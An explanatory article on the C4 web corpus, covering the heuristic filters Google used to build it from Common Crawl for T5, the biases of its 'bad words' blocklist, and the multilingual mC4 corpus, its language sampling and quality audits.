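# C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus: how Google filtered Common Crawl to train T5

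## How C4 was made from one month of Common Crawl

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a collection of English text from about 365 million web pages. Researchers at Google assembled it in 2019 to train a language model called T5, and it became one of the standard public datasets for training and studying language models. By the usual count, it holds 156 billion tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, typically a word or part of one (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). A model processes most of its tokens during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns from raw, unlabelled text to predict missing or upcoming text.

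Google's researchers started from a public copy of the web and removed most of it with heuristic filters. These filters are hand-written rules that keep or drop a line or a page, and they don't use a trained model to judge quality. The rules are simple enough that anyone can apply them to a single page by hand.

### Common Crawl and its files

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that has crawled public web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Its *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* now holds more than 300 billion pages. Common Crawl releases new material in batches called snapshots. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million registered domains, or 382 TiB uncompressed (a TiB, or tebibyte, is about 1.1 trillion bytes).

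C4 comes from a single Common Crawl snapshot, 2019-18. According to Common Crawl's *April 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019), the snapshot contains 2.5 billion pages and 198 TiB of data. The crawler collected the pages between 18 and 26 April, so the "month" of Common Crawl used for C4 covers nine days. The crawler also sent each website a header requesting English content, which skewed the pages towards English before Google filtered them.

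Each snapshot comes in several file formats, which Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes. WARC files hold the raw pages, including their HTML, and a record of the exchange between crawler and server, while WET files hold only the text. For April 2019, the compressed WARC files take up 44.86 TiB and the WET files 6.96 TiB, so starting from WET means far less to download and no HTML to parse.

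Google started from Common Crawl's WET files, but the program that produces them leaves in a lot of menus and other boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues measured the effect by training small models (1.71 billion parameters) on about 28 billion tokens, some on WET text and others on text they had extracted from the WARC files with trafilatura, an open-source tool. The models trained on the WARC text did clearly better. Some of C4's rules were useful because they removed menus that a better extractor would have already excluded.

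### Why T5 needed a new corpus

T5 stands for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) gave every language task the same format, with text as both input and output. For translation, they put "translate English to German:" before the sentence. For classification, they trained the model to write the name of the class. The shared format let them change one factor at a time and compare the results across dozens of tasks. The factors were the model's architecture, the pretraining task, the pretraining text, the method of adapting the model to a task afterwards, and scale. They intended the work as a survey of existing techniques, not a new method.

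The baseline T5 model had about 220 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest had 11 billion. In pretraining, the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens in a passage with markers, one for each run of missing tokens, and trained the model to fill the gaps. A baseline run used 2^35 tokens, about 34 billion. This was only part of C4, so no text was repeated during the run.

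Raffel and colleagues tested whether C4's size mattered by cutting it down and repeating what remained during training. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the baseline model averaged 83.28 with no repetition. Sixty-four passes over half a billion tokens gave 82.87, a drop small enough to be noise between runs, but 4,096 passes over 8 million tokens gave 76.34. The baseline would therefore have done nearly as well with a corpus far smaller than C4. The researchers still recommended a large one, because longer training helps, bigger models may memorise repeated text more readily, and more web text is easy to get.

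Common Crawl was producing about 20 TB of extracted text a month, but Raffel and colleagues judged that most of it was not natural language. It was largely gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. Much of the rest, such as source code, placeholder text and offensive language, was of no use for their tasks. Other groups had already filtered Common Crawl, but they used fewer rules, did not release the result, or kept only one kind of text, such as news, pages under Creative Commons licences, or paired sentences for machine translation.

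### The rules

The T5 paper lists the rules in half a page. The cleaning script that Google released with it contains several more. A copy of the script is in the lines deleted by *Update files from the datasets library (from 1.9.0)*, a change to the code library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. In both the paper and the script, a "line" is the text between two line breaks in the WET file, so it can be a menu item, a heading or a whole paragraph.

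| What goes | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Does not end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark | Paper and script |
| Line | Has fewer than 3 words | Paper and script |
| Line | Contains the word "Javascript" | Paper and script |
| Line | Ends in three dots | Script only |
| Line | Contains "terms of use", "privacy policy", "cookie policy", "uses cookies", "use of cookies" or "use cookies" | Script only |
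| Line | Contains an extremely long "word" | Script only |
| Page | Has fewer than 5 sentences | Paper and script |
| Page | Contains "lorem ipsum" | Paper and script |
| Page | Contains a curly bracket, "{" | Paper and script |
| Page | Contains a word on the blocklist | Paper and script |
| Page | Has a probability below 0.99 of being English | Paper and script |
| Page | Runs to more than 190,000 characters | Script only |
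| Page | Has the same web address as another page in the snapshot | Script only |
| Repeated text | Occurs more than once in the corpus | Paper (three-sentence spans); script (whole lines) |

The reasons for most of these rules are easy to infer. Menu items, buttons and captions rarely end in a full stop, while sentences nearly always do. Many pages carry a notice asking visitors to enable Javascript. "Lorem ipsum" begins the dummy Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Curly brackets are common in programming languages but rare in prose. The blocklist is a public file named "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". A single match excludes the whole page, and critics later objected to whose writing this removed. Google tested for English with langdetect, an off-the-shelf program that guesses a text's language and gives a probability for the guess.

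The limit on word length catches long, unbroken strings of characters that aren't real words. A Dutch adaptation of the code, hosted on Hugging Face, sets the limit at 1,000 characters. The script also deletes bracketed footnote numbers and Wikipedia's "edit" and "citation needed" tags from inside lines, without removing the whole line or page.

The order of the tests matters more than the paper suggests. Raffel and colleagues wrote that they removed any page with a curly bracket, but the script looks for the bracket only on lines that have already passed the tests for punctuation, length and the word "Javascript". A line of code tends to end in a semicolon or a bracket, so the punctuation test drops that line before the bracket test runs, and the rest of the page stays. The blocklist works the same way, so an obscene word removes the whole page if it appears in a proper sentence, but not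 if it appears in a menu or an unpunctuated headline.

The script matches a blocklisted word only if there is a character other than a letter on each side of it. This prevents matches inside longer, harmless words, but the script also misses a blocklisted word at the very start of a line because no character comes before it. The Dutch adaptation fixes this, and it also searches the whole page before dropping any lines.

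The build script, another file on Hugging Face, runs the whole sequence as follows:

1. Split the WET files into pages and drop those over the length limit.
2. Strip tracking codes and the "www." from web addresses, then keep one page per address.
3. Clean each page line by line.
4. Remove duplicated text.
5. Run the English test.
6. Set aside roughly one page in a thousand, by a hash of its address, as a validation set for checking models on text they have not trained on.

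The English test comes late because cleaning can change which language dominates a page, according to a comment in the code. For example, an English article surrounded by French navigation menus is much more likely to pass after cleaning removes the menus.

### Duplicates

The paper's deduplication rule removes all but one copy of any run of three consecutive sentences that occurs more than once in the dataset. For example, a page with sentences A, B, C, D and E contains the runs ABC, BCD and CDE. If BCD also occurs elsewhere in the dataset, the rule keeps only one copy of it. The rule doesn't remove a stock sentence that has different neighbours on every page, because no run containing that sentence repeats.

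The surviving script instead compares whole lines, ignoring capital letters. When several pages share a line, the script keeps it on one page and removes it from the rest. It chooses the page using a hash of the web address, so the choice is effectively arbitrary. It also removes repeated lines within a page. It then counts sentences again and drops any page with fewer than five left.

Penedo and colleagues give yet another description, in which the windows are three lines long. The descriptions most likely differ because the code changed. The script is labelled version 2.3.0, with the note "Deduplicate lines within a page", and a leftover comment mentions a maximum window size that the code no longer uses. An earlier version probably slid a window over sentences. Anyone who rebuilds C4 from the later script will probably get a slightly different corpus from the paper's.

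### One page, run through by hand

Here is an invented recipe page as it might look in a WET file, with the script's verdict on each line.

| Line on the page | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home / Recipes / About / Contact | Dropped | No end punctuation |
| Lemon Drizzle Cake | Dropped | No end punctuation |
| Please enable Javascript to print this recipe. | Dropped | Contains "Javascript" |
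| This cake keeps for four days in a tin. It tastes better on the second. | Kept | 2 sentences |
| 200 g butter, softened | Dropped | No end punctuation |
| 3 large eggs | Dropped | No end punctuation |
| Heat the oven to 180 degrees. | Kept | 1 sentence |
| Beat the butter with the sugar, then add the eggs one at a time. Fold in the flour. | Kept | 2 sentences |
| Bake for 45 minutes and pour the syrup over the warm cake. | Kept | 1 sentence |
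| Serves eight. | Dropped | Only 2 words |
| We use cookies to improve your visit. | Dropped | Contains "use cookies" |

The four remaining lines contain six sentences, so the page meets the five-sentence minimum. C4 would store the recipe without its title or ingredients. The text still reads as fluent English, which was the aim, but nobody could bake from it. Titles can stay if they end in terminal punctuation. The sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4*, a notice for a barbecue class in Missoula, keeps its headline because it ends in an exclamation mark.

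The cookie rule shows how literally the filters work. Under the paper's list of rules alone, the cookie notice would have stayed, but the script removes it. The script would also remove "For a quicker base, use cookies instead of pastry," because that sentence contains the phrase "use cookies".

The next step removes duplicates. The line "Heat the oven to 180 degrees." must appear on many recipe pages. The script compares text line by line and keeps a repeated line on only one page in the corpus, so this page almost certainly loses it. That leaves five sentences, the minimum, and the page would be removed if it lost one more shared line. Under the paper's three-sentence rule, the oven line would stay because the sentences around it are specific to this page.

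If the site's template misfires, the baking line might read "Bake for 45 minutes and pour the syrup over the {cake_name}." The line ends in a full stop, has enough words and does not mention Javascript, so it reaches the bracket test, and the script discards the entire page because the line contains a curly bracket. If the brackets are in the title instead, as in "{Lemon Drizzle Cake}", they have no effect, because the script removes the title before it tests for brackets. Read literally, the paper's rule would delete the page in both cases.

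### Three versions, and why the numbers disagree

Google described how it made C4 and published the script, but running the script costs thousands of dollars, as Dodge, Sap and colleagues pointed out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). Their group at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, put finished copies online at three levels of filtering.

| Version | Filters | Documents | Tokens | Compressed size |
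|---|---|---|---|---|
| en.noclean | English test only | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.3 TB |
| en.noblocklist | All except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 380 GB |
| en (C4 itself) | All | 365 million | 156 billion | 305 GB |

C4 keeps about a third of the English pages but only a ninth of their tokens, because the line rules also remove lines from the pages that are kept. About one in seven of the snapshot's 2.5 billion pages has any text in C4.

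"English test only" is nearly right, but the build script also applies the length limit and the one-page-per-address step to the unfiltered version. It tests the language of the raw text for the unfiltered version and of the cleaned text for C4, so a few pages may be in C4 but missing from the supposedly larger unfiltered version. The 395 million figure also looks slightly high, since the dataset card on Hugging Face gives 393.8 million.

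C4's size in bytes depends mostly on compression. The 305 GB figure is for the compressed download. Unpacked, the same files take up about 829 GB according to the dataset card, while Raffel and colleagues give "about 750 GB" in their text and 745 GB in a table. The gap between 745 and 829 probably comes from units and metadata. If the 745 is in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones, it equals 800 billion bytes. That leaves about 80 bytes a page, roughly what the web address and timestamp stored with each text would need. TensorFlow's catalogue lists Google's own build at 806.87 GiB (binary gigabytes), with two more fields per page and a slightly different number of pages.

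Token counts for C4 differ because they depend on how the text is split. Dodge and colleagues counted 156 billion tokens with spaCy, a language-processing library whose tokenizer splits text roughly into words and punctuation marks. In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues used the Unicode standard's rules for word boundaries and counted 153.6 billion in the same 364,868,892 documents. Most language models use vocabularies of word pieces, which usually raise the total because a rare word counts as several tokens. *Rephrasing the Web*, a 2024 paper on rewriting training text, gives a figure of "over 170 billion", and *RedPajama*, a 2024 paper on an open training dataset, gives 175 billion.

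A figure such as 172 billion tokens is in the same range. The count can also be lower. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, reports 138 billion tokens for C4, or nearly six bytes per token, compared with about five for spaCy. The text is essentially the same in every case, but token counts from different papers are comparable only when the tokenizer is the same.

A figure in circulation for C4, "more than 365 million domains", is a mistake in the introduction to Dodge and colleagues' paper. Their table gives 365 million as the number of documents, and its caption defines a document as the text from a single web address. A domain such as nytimes.com can supply many thousands of documents. Even the whole November 2026 snapshot, with six times as many pages as C4, covers only 34.2 million registered domains.

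## What the filters gained and what the "bad words" list removed

Filtering improved T5, but Raffel and colleagues tested the rules only together. They pretrained their baseline model from scratch twice, once on C4 and once on an unfiltered version of the same snapshot, using about 34 billion tokens each time. They did the same with four much smaller collections. The table gives the results on GLUE, its harder successor SuperGLUE, and SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

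| Pretraining text | Size | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 |
| C4 without the filters | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 68.04 | 78.78 |
| C4, news sites only | 35 GB | 83.83 | 72.38 | 80.39 |
| Filtered pages popular on Reddit | 17 GB | 84.03 | 71.40 | 81.42 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.85 | 68.01 | 81.29 |
| Wikipedia and books | 20 GB | 83.65 | 73.24 | 82.08 |

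The filters added 3.3 points on SuperGLUE and 2.1 on SQuAD, with smaller gains in summarisation and in translation from English into German, French and Romanian. The paper describes the unfiltered text as the worst on every task, though Wikipedia alone scored 0.03 points lower on SuperGLUE. The comparison probably understates the benefit of cleaning, because the "unfiltered" text had still passed the English test using langdetect, which tends to give gibberish a low score.

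A model pretrained on Wikipedia and books scored higher on SuperGLUE than one pretrained on C4, with a fortieth of the text. Nearly all of that lead comes from MultiRC, a SuperGLUE reading comprehension test whose passages come largely from fiction. The share of MultiRC questions that the model answered entirely correctly rose from 25.78% with C4 to 50.93% with Wikipedia and books. Similarly, pretraining on news text raised the score on ReCoRD, a test built from news articles, from 68.16 to 73.72. Raffel and colleagues concluded that pretraining on text similar to a test's passages helps. They found this unsurprising but unsatisfying, because they wanted a model that could adapt to any kind of text. Narrow sources also supply less text. When they kept only the C4 pages that people had shared on Reddit, about 2 GB remained, and they had to filter twelve months of Common Crawl to reach 17 GB.

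### Which rules did the work

In 2024, Penedo and colleagues, a group that by then included Raffel, tested C4's filters separately. They were building FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, and noticed that models trained on the much older C4 still did better on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage. So they took the snapshot C4 was made from, extracted and deduplicated the text with their own methods, and added C4's rules to see which ones accounted for the difference. For each variant they trained two models, the same size as in their comparison of WET and WARC text, and averaged the scores.

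| Rule | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Lines must end in punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from any single rule |
| Word length | 4.3% | Small gain |
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | Small gain |
| "Lorem ipsum", Javascript, policy notices | Under 0.5% each | Not tested separately |
| All of these except punctuation | About 7% | Larger gain than punctuation alone |
| All of these together | Not given | Level with C4 |

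The punctuation rule is therefore the most useful single rule, but it also removes by far the most text. The other rules together helped more while removing less than a quarter as much. FineWeb kept all of them, and Penedo and colleagues replaced the punctuation rule with a gentler one that discards a whole page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This removes about 10% of tokens. The invented recipe page would keep its title and ingredients, because more than half of its lines end in a full stop. With two more new rules, against pages full of repeated lines and pages full of very short ones, FineWeb outperformed C4 while removing less text.

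Google worked from WET files, which contain more menu text than FineWeb's text does, so the punctuation rule may have done more good than harm in 2019. HellaSwag also tests how well a model continues ordinary prose, so training on a corpus without lists and headings could help on that benchmark but not on others.

The blocklist is missing from the rules that Penedo and colleagues name in this experiment.

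### A list made for search suggestions

The list is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, from the stock photo company Shutterstock, which describes it as a filter for its autocomplete server and recommendation engine. Shutterstock chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It called the choice subjective and invited the public to add words.

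Google deleted entire web pages using a list also used for autocomplete. An overcautious list does little harm in autocomplete, because a user who types "se" and misses one suggestion can still type the whole word.

Google used the "bad words" list partly for practical reasons. One of C4's creators told Orr, in an interview described in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* (2023), that none of the nine engineers on the team was "the dataset person". The engineers didn't want to decide for themselves what counted as acceptable web content, and Google would not have let them publish their own exclusion list. A public list written by someone else solved both problems. The creator called it "the best bad option" and said the loss of text by and about marginalised people was "somewhat expected but not intended".

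The list also affected how T5 splits words. Google built the English part of T5's vocabulary from the filtered C4, so the vocabulary has no entry for "sex" and T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex", as Dodge and colleagues point out.

### Why long pages go first

The version of C4 made without the blocklist has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. The blocklist removed 30 million of those documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of the tokens (21%). The removed pages therefore average about 1,400 tokens, while the pages left in C4 average 427. Using the dataset card's slightly lower document count changes these figures very little.

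A rule that removes a page for containing a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages. Suppose each word on a page has the same small chance p of being on the list, independently of the others. A page of n words is kept only if none of them is on the list, which has probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of removal is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative p of one in 10,000, the rule would remove about 1% of 100-word pages, 10% of 1,000-word pages and 63% of 10,000-word pages.

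| Words on the page | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 427 | 4% |
| 1,400 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 20,000 | 86% |

In this example, a long essay is far more likely to be removed than a short product description, even though the language is equally clean on every page. Real pages are less uniform, since a pornographic page may contain dozens of obscene words and most other pages none. But the formula does mean that the difference between 1,400 and 427 tokens is not by itself evidence that the removed pages were cruder, because some of that difference would appear even if they weren't.

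Long pages also contain much of the web's careful writing, such as court rulings, medical articles and chapters of novels. The blocklist may have contributed to C4's weak result on the fiction passages in MultiRC, but Raffel and colleagues didn't test this by training a model without it.

### Whose pages disappeared

Dodge and colleagues examined the removed pages in three ways, starting with topics. They took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages, represented each by its most distinctive words, and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 50 groups. Sixteen groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some of these other groups consisted of hate speech, but much of the remaining 69% was plainly harmless.

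Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 patterns of words that name a gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how strongly each was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association. They then read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. With a sample that small, either figure could easily be off by ten points or more. They judged most of the removed pages with these words to be offensive or sexual, which counts in the blocklist's favour, but a filter that is wrong about a third of the time on pages mentioning "gay" is still a poor one.

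The best-known result concerns dialect. Dodge and colleagues classified the English on each page because nobody can reliably tell who wrote a web page, and they thought it ethically questionable to try. They used an existing statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data about race and ethnicity. The model estimates the probability of each of four varieties of English for a given text, and they assigned each page to the most likely one.

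| Variety of English | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the pages in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The blocklist was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English as one in White-aligned English, but the absolute numbers are small. If the 0.07% left in C4 (about 256,000 pages) is the 58% that survived, the blocklist removed roughly 185,000 pages in African American English, out of some 30 million removed in total. Even without the blocklist, the dialect model would have put only about 0.1% of the corpus in that category. Most of the scarcity therefore comes from the web, the crawl, the other filters, or the dialect model itself.

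The weak point of the test is the dialect model, which was trained on tweets. Web pages are longer than tweets and usually edited. A Black journalist writing for a newspaper will normally use standard English, which the model would count as White-aligned, so the 42% is a removal rate for a style of writing, not for Black authors. The measure may also be partly circular, because the blocklist includes a reclaimed slur that is common in some African American speech. A page with that word would probably score higher for the dialect and would certainly be at risk of removal. The blocklist does delete writing in this dialect, but these problems make the exact rate hard to interpret.

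Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to filter web text. They expected models trained on the filtered text to work badly for the people whose writing had been removed, but they did not train any models to test this. They also noted that hateful text often contains no listed word.

### What filtering does to a model

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They started from a version of C4 made without the blocklist and removed text in different ways, including with the blocklist itself and with Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1 and was trained on rated forum comments. They measured how often each model produced toxic text when prompted and how well it could learn to recognise toxic text. The changes below are relative to the model trained on the full starting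 version.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, drop scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, drop scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, drop scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

As Google intended, a model trained without the listed words produces noticeably less toxic text, which is the best argument for using the blocklist. But the list is wasteful, since filtering with the Perspective classifier achieved almost the same reduction while deleting a third less text. The comparison somewhat favors Perspective, because Longpre and colleagues also used it to score the models' output.

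Both kinds of filter made models slightly worse at spotting abuse, a drawback for anyone building a moderation tool. Filtering with Perspective also lowered question-answering scores, by 1.2% at the 0.7 threshold and 2.0% at 0.5, though having less training text may partly explain the drop. When Longpre and colleagues instead filtered for quality, keeping pages that resembled Wikipedia and books, question answering improved but toxic output increased. C4's rules filter for both quality and safety, even though the two goals conflict.

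### Men, women and the word list

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared seven filters on newer pages, from the August 2024 snapshot. The study identified sentences naming people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded each person's gender and origin. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. For people the study classes as post-colonial, a category that also includes minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Perspective, at a strict threshold, removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of the sentences for every group.

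The gap between men and women is clear, but pornography explains part of it. Among Western women in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women overall. The ethnic pattern is the opposite of the dialect result, since the list removed fewer sentences about post-colonial people than about Westerners of the same gender. Both findings can be true because writing about a group differs from writing in its dialect, and people famous enough for Wikidata tend to appear in news and reference prose. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted single sentences, but C4 drops the whole page, so its losses would be larger.

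### Adding toxic text on purpose

All of this assumes that training a model on less toxic text makes it safer in the end. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned that assumption in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the mixture. As expected, the raw models became more toxic. With 10% 4chan text, the score on Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups, rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100.

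The order reversed when the researchers tried to detoxify the models. One method, steering, finds directions in a model's internal activity that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the activity towards the harmless side as the model writes. With weak steering, the C4-only model scored 36.3 and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 16.3, with almost no difference in general language ability. A common form of training on preferred answers showed the same pattern (38.9 against 27.5). The benefit of steering began to shrink when 4chan text exceeded 10%. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on enough toxic examples forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress without damaging much else.

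That result weakens the general case for deleting offensive text before training, at least for models that go through further training before release, as nearly all do now. It is weaker evidence about the blocklist in particular. The models were small, and the experiment used 4chan posts without restoring the pages removed from C4. Those posts are very different from the medical pages and court rulings that the blocklist caught by accident.

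The closest evidence of what happens without the word list comes from FineWeb, which matched C4 on HellaSwag without using it. The list therefore does not seem necessary for that kind of ability, although the datasets also differ in other ways that could affect the result. To remove pornography, Penedo and colleagues blocked known adult sites by their web addresses before applying any other filter. This method doesn't remove a page about breast cancer because of the words it contains, but it misses explicit stories on general-purpose sites.

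## mC4, the version in 101 languages

C4 was designed as an English corpus. In 2020 a team at Google that included Raffel built a multilingual T5, changing the original recipe as little as they could. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) describes the model and mC4, the corpus the team made for it, which holds 6.6 billion pages and 6.3 trillion tokens.

### Which rules changed

One Common Crawl snapshot had supplied plenty of English for C4 but too little text in rarer languages, so Xue and colleagues built mC4 from all 71 snapshots released by then.

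They also had to replace the punctuation rule. Hindi sentences usually end in a vertical stroke and Chinese ones in a small circle, while Thai sentences usually have no closing mark, so C4's rule would have deleted nearly everything in those languages. For mC4, a page instead needs at least three lines of 200 or more characters. A page that passes keeps its short headings and menu items, unless deduplication removes them. The invented recipe page would fail, since its longest line has fewer than 100 characters. The new rule also affects scripts differently. Two hundred characters is about 35 words of English but more than 100 words of Chinese, so a Chinese page needs paragraphs with much more content to pass.

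Xue and colleagues identified each page's language with cld3, a small neural network from Google. They dropped pages where its confidence was below 70% and kept every language with at least 10,000 pages. This left 107 labels, but six are for Bulgarian, Chinese, Greek, Hindi, Japanese and Russian written in the Latin alphabet, so the paper counts 101 languages.

mC4 kept C4's line deduplication and blocklist. Google checked each page against the public word list for its language, so pages in languages without a list weren't filtered this way. In Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words, some listed terms appeared inside common, harmless words. Google later found that a few such terms were each removing more than 10% of a language's pages.

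mC4 also has its own English section, which is not C4. It has 3.07 billion pages, about eight times as many, and they passed different rules.

Xue and colleagues tested the line-length rule by training a 1.2-billion-parameter model on text filtered without it. They compared this model with one trained with the rule on XNLI, a test in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained both models for the task on English examples only and then tested them in 15 languages, which is called zero-shot transfer.

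| Language | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 81.1 | 79.1 |
| English | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| Spanish | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Hindi | 77.6 | 74.4 |
| Turkish | 80.1 | 76.9 |
| Swahili | 75.4 | 69.4 |

The rule improved results most in Swahili and hardly at all in English. It made almost no difference to the average score on XQuAD, a reading comprehension test in 11 languages (77.8 against 77.6), so the evidence for it comes mainly from XNLI.

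### How often to show each language

English makes up 46% of mC4's pages. Yoruba, the language with the fewest pages, has about 50,000, or less than 0.001% of the total. If the model had been trained on each language in proportion to its share of the corpus, it would have learned almost no Yoruba.

Xue and colleagues evened out the shares with a formula from earlier multilingual models, p(L) ∝ |L|^0.3, where |L| is the number of pages in language L and p(L) is the probability of drawing the next training example from that language. An exponent of 1 would keep the original proportions, and an exponent of 0 would give every language the same share. With 0.3, English got 8.2 times as much of the training as Nepali, though it has 1,058 times as many pages.

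The last column below is a rough calculation from the trillion tokens on which Google trained each mT5 model.

| Language | Pages | Share of training | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.07 billion | 5.67% | 0.02 |
| Nepali | 2.9 million | 0.69% | 2 |
| Yoruba | 0.05 million | 0.20% | 40 |

A model starts to memorise the few pages available in a small language if it trains on them too often (overfitting), and it learns less than it could from a large language if it trains on it too rarely (underfitting). Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 lifted the XNLI score for Russian from 81.5 to 82.8 but cut Swahili's from 75.4 to 70.6. Lowering it to 0.2 raised Urdu's score slightly, from 73.5 to 73.9, but reduced the scores of all other languages except Swahili, which stayed the same. Both settings averaged 80.7, against 81.1 for 0.3, so 0.3 was a reasonable choice but not a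 critical one.

Those tests used a mid-sized model, and repetition does more harm in larger ones. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UniMax*, trained models of three sizes with mT5's sampling rule and tracked how well each predicted Yoruba text held back from training. They found no obvious overfitting at 1.2 billion parameters, weak overfitting at 3.7 billion and conspicuous overfitting at 13 billion. They estimated more than 100 passes over the text in the smallest languages. The table's figure for Yoruba is lower, probably because they assumed four characters per token, while mT5's tokens for Yoruba are about two characters long.

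Their alternative, UniMax, limits repetition by capping every language at the same fixed number of passes over its text. It goes through the languages from smallest to largest and gives each an equal share of the remaining training budget, up to that cap. The larger languages divide whatever is left. On TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in each language, UniMax beat mT5's rule by 0.4 to 1.3 points, depending on model size.

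### What mT5 achieved

Google released mT5 in five sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest scored 85.0 on zero-shot XNLI, against 79.2 for XLM-R, an earlier model trained on Common Crawl text in 100 languages. But XLM-R had only 550 million parameters. The 1.2-billion-parameter mT5, which takes about as much computation to run on this task as XLM-R, scored 81.1. XLM-R's developers had reported a higher score for their model, 80.9, so most of mT5's lead came from its size.

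Covering 101 languages made mT5 slightly worse than T5 at English. On SQuAD, the largest mT5 scored 95.6 for overlap with the correct answers, while the largest T5 scored 96.2. The gap was wider between the smallest models, with mT5 at 84.7 and T5 at 87.2.

mT5 also had an odd habit after training on English questions alone. Asked to copy an answer out of a Spanish passage, it might write "six years" where the passage had "seis años". Xue and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing a little mC4 text back into this later training, one part in a hundred. In the two smallest models, that cut the number of answers that didn't appear in the passage by more than 70%.

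### Reading the corpus

For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had people read samples of mC4 to find out whether, for example, its Corsican section is in Corsican, which good benchmark scores don't reveal. They recruited 51 volunteers from the language-technology community, who together were proficient in about 70 languages, to judge samples from five public datasets. For mC4, the volunteers judged about 100 lines for each of 48 language labels. When no speaker was available, they used dictionaries and web searches.

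The volunteers marked each line as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. They were generous, counting single words and boilerplate as correct. With every language weighted equally, 72.4% of the lines were correct, 16.0% were in the wrong language and 11.4% were not language. With languages weighted by their amount of text, 92.7% were correct.

mT5's sampling rule gave small languages extra weight, so neither average describes the text it was trained on. Weighting the audited languages by their share of mT5's training gives an average of roughly 84%. The audited languages were not a random sample, and with a sample of 100 lines, the figure for any single language can be off by up to ten points.

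| Label | Correct | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| English | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Yoruba | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Marathi | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Shona | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Corsican | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Luxembourgish | 17% | 8% | 75% |
| Chinese in Latin letters | 5% | 64% | 31% |

Less than half of the text was correct under nine of the 48 labels, and four of those nine were for languages transcribed into the Latin alphabet. The section labeled "Japanese in Latin letters" contained Spanish, French, English and Portuguese.

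Mislabeled pages make up a larger share of small languages' sections mostly because the web has so many more pages in English. Suppose a classifier mistakes one English page in 10,000 for a language that has 100,000 genuine pages on the web. With 3 billion English pages, it would make 300,000 such mistakes, and three-quarters of the small language's section would be English. Mistakes in the other direction would be a negligible share of the 3 billion English pages.

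cld3 also mislabels pages in languages it was never trained to recognise. Much of mC4's Shona is Kinyarwanda, a related language, and much of its Hawaiian is Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. Developers had little chance of noticing because they tuned and tested their corpora mainly on large languages. Size doesn't fully explain the errors, however, since Yoruba did well despite being the smallest language, while Marathi did badly with 7.8 million pages.

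### Cleaning up mC4

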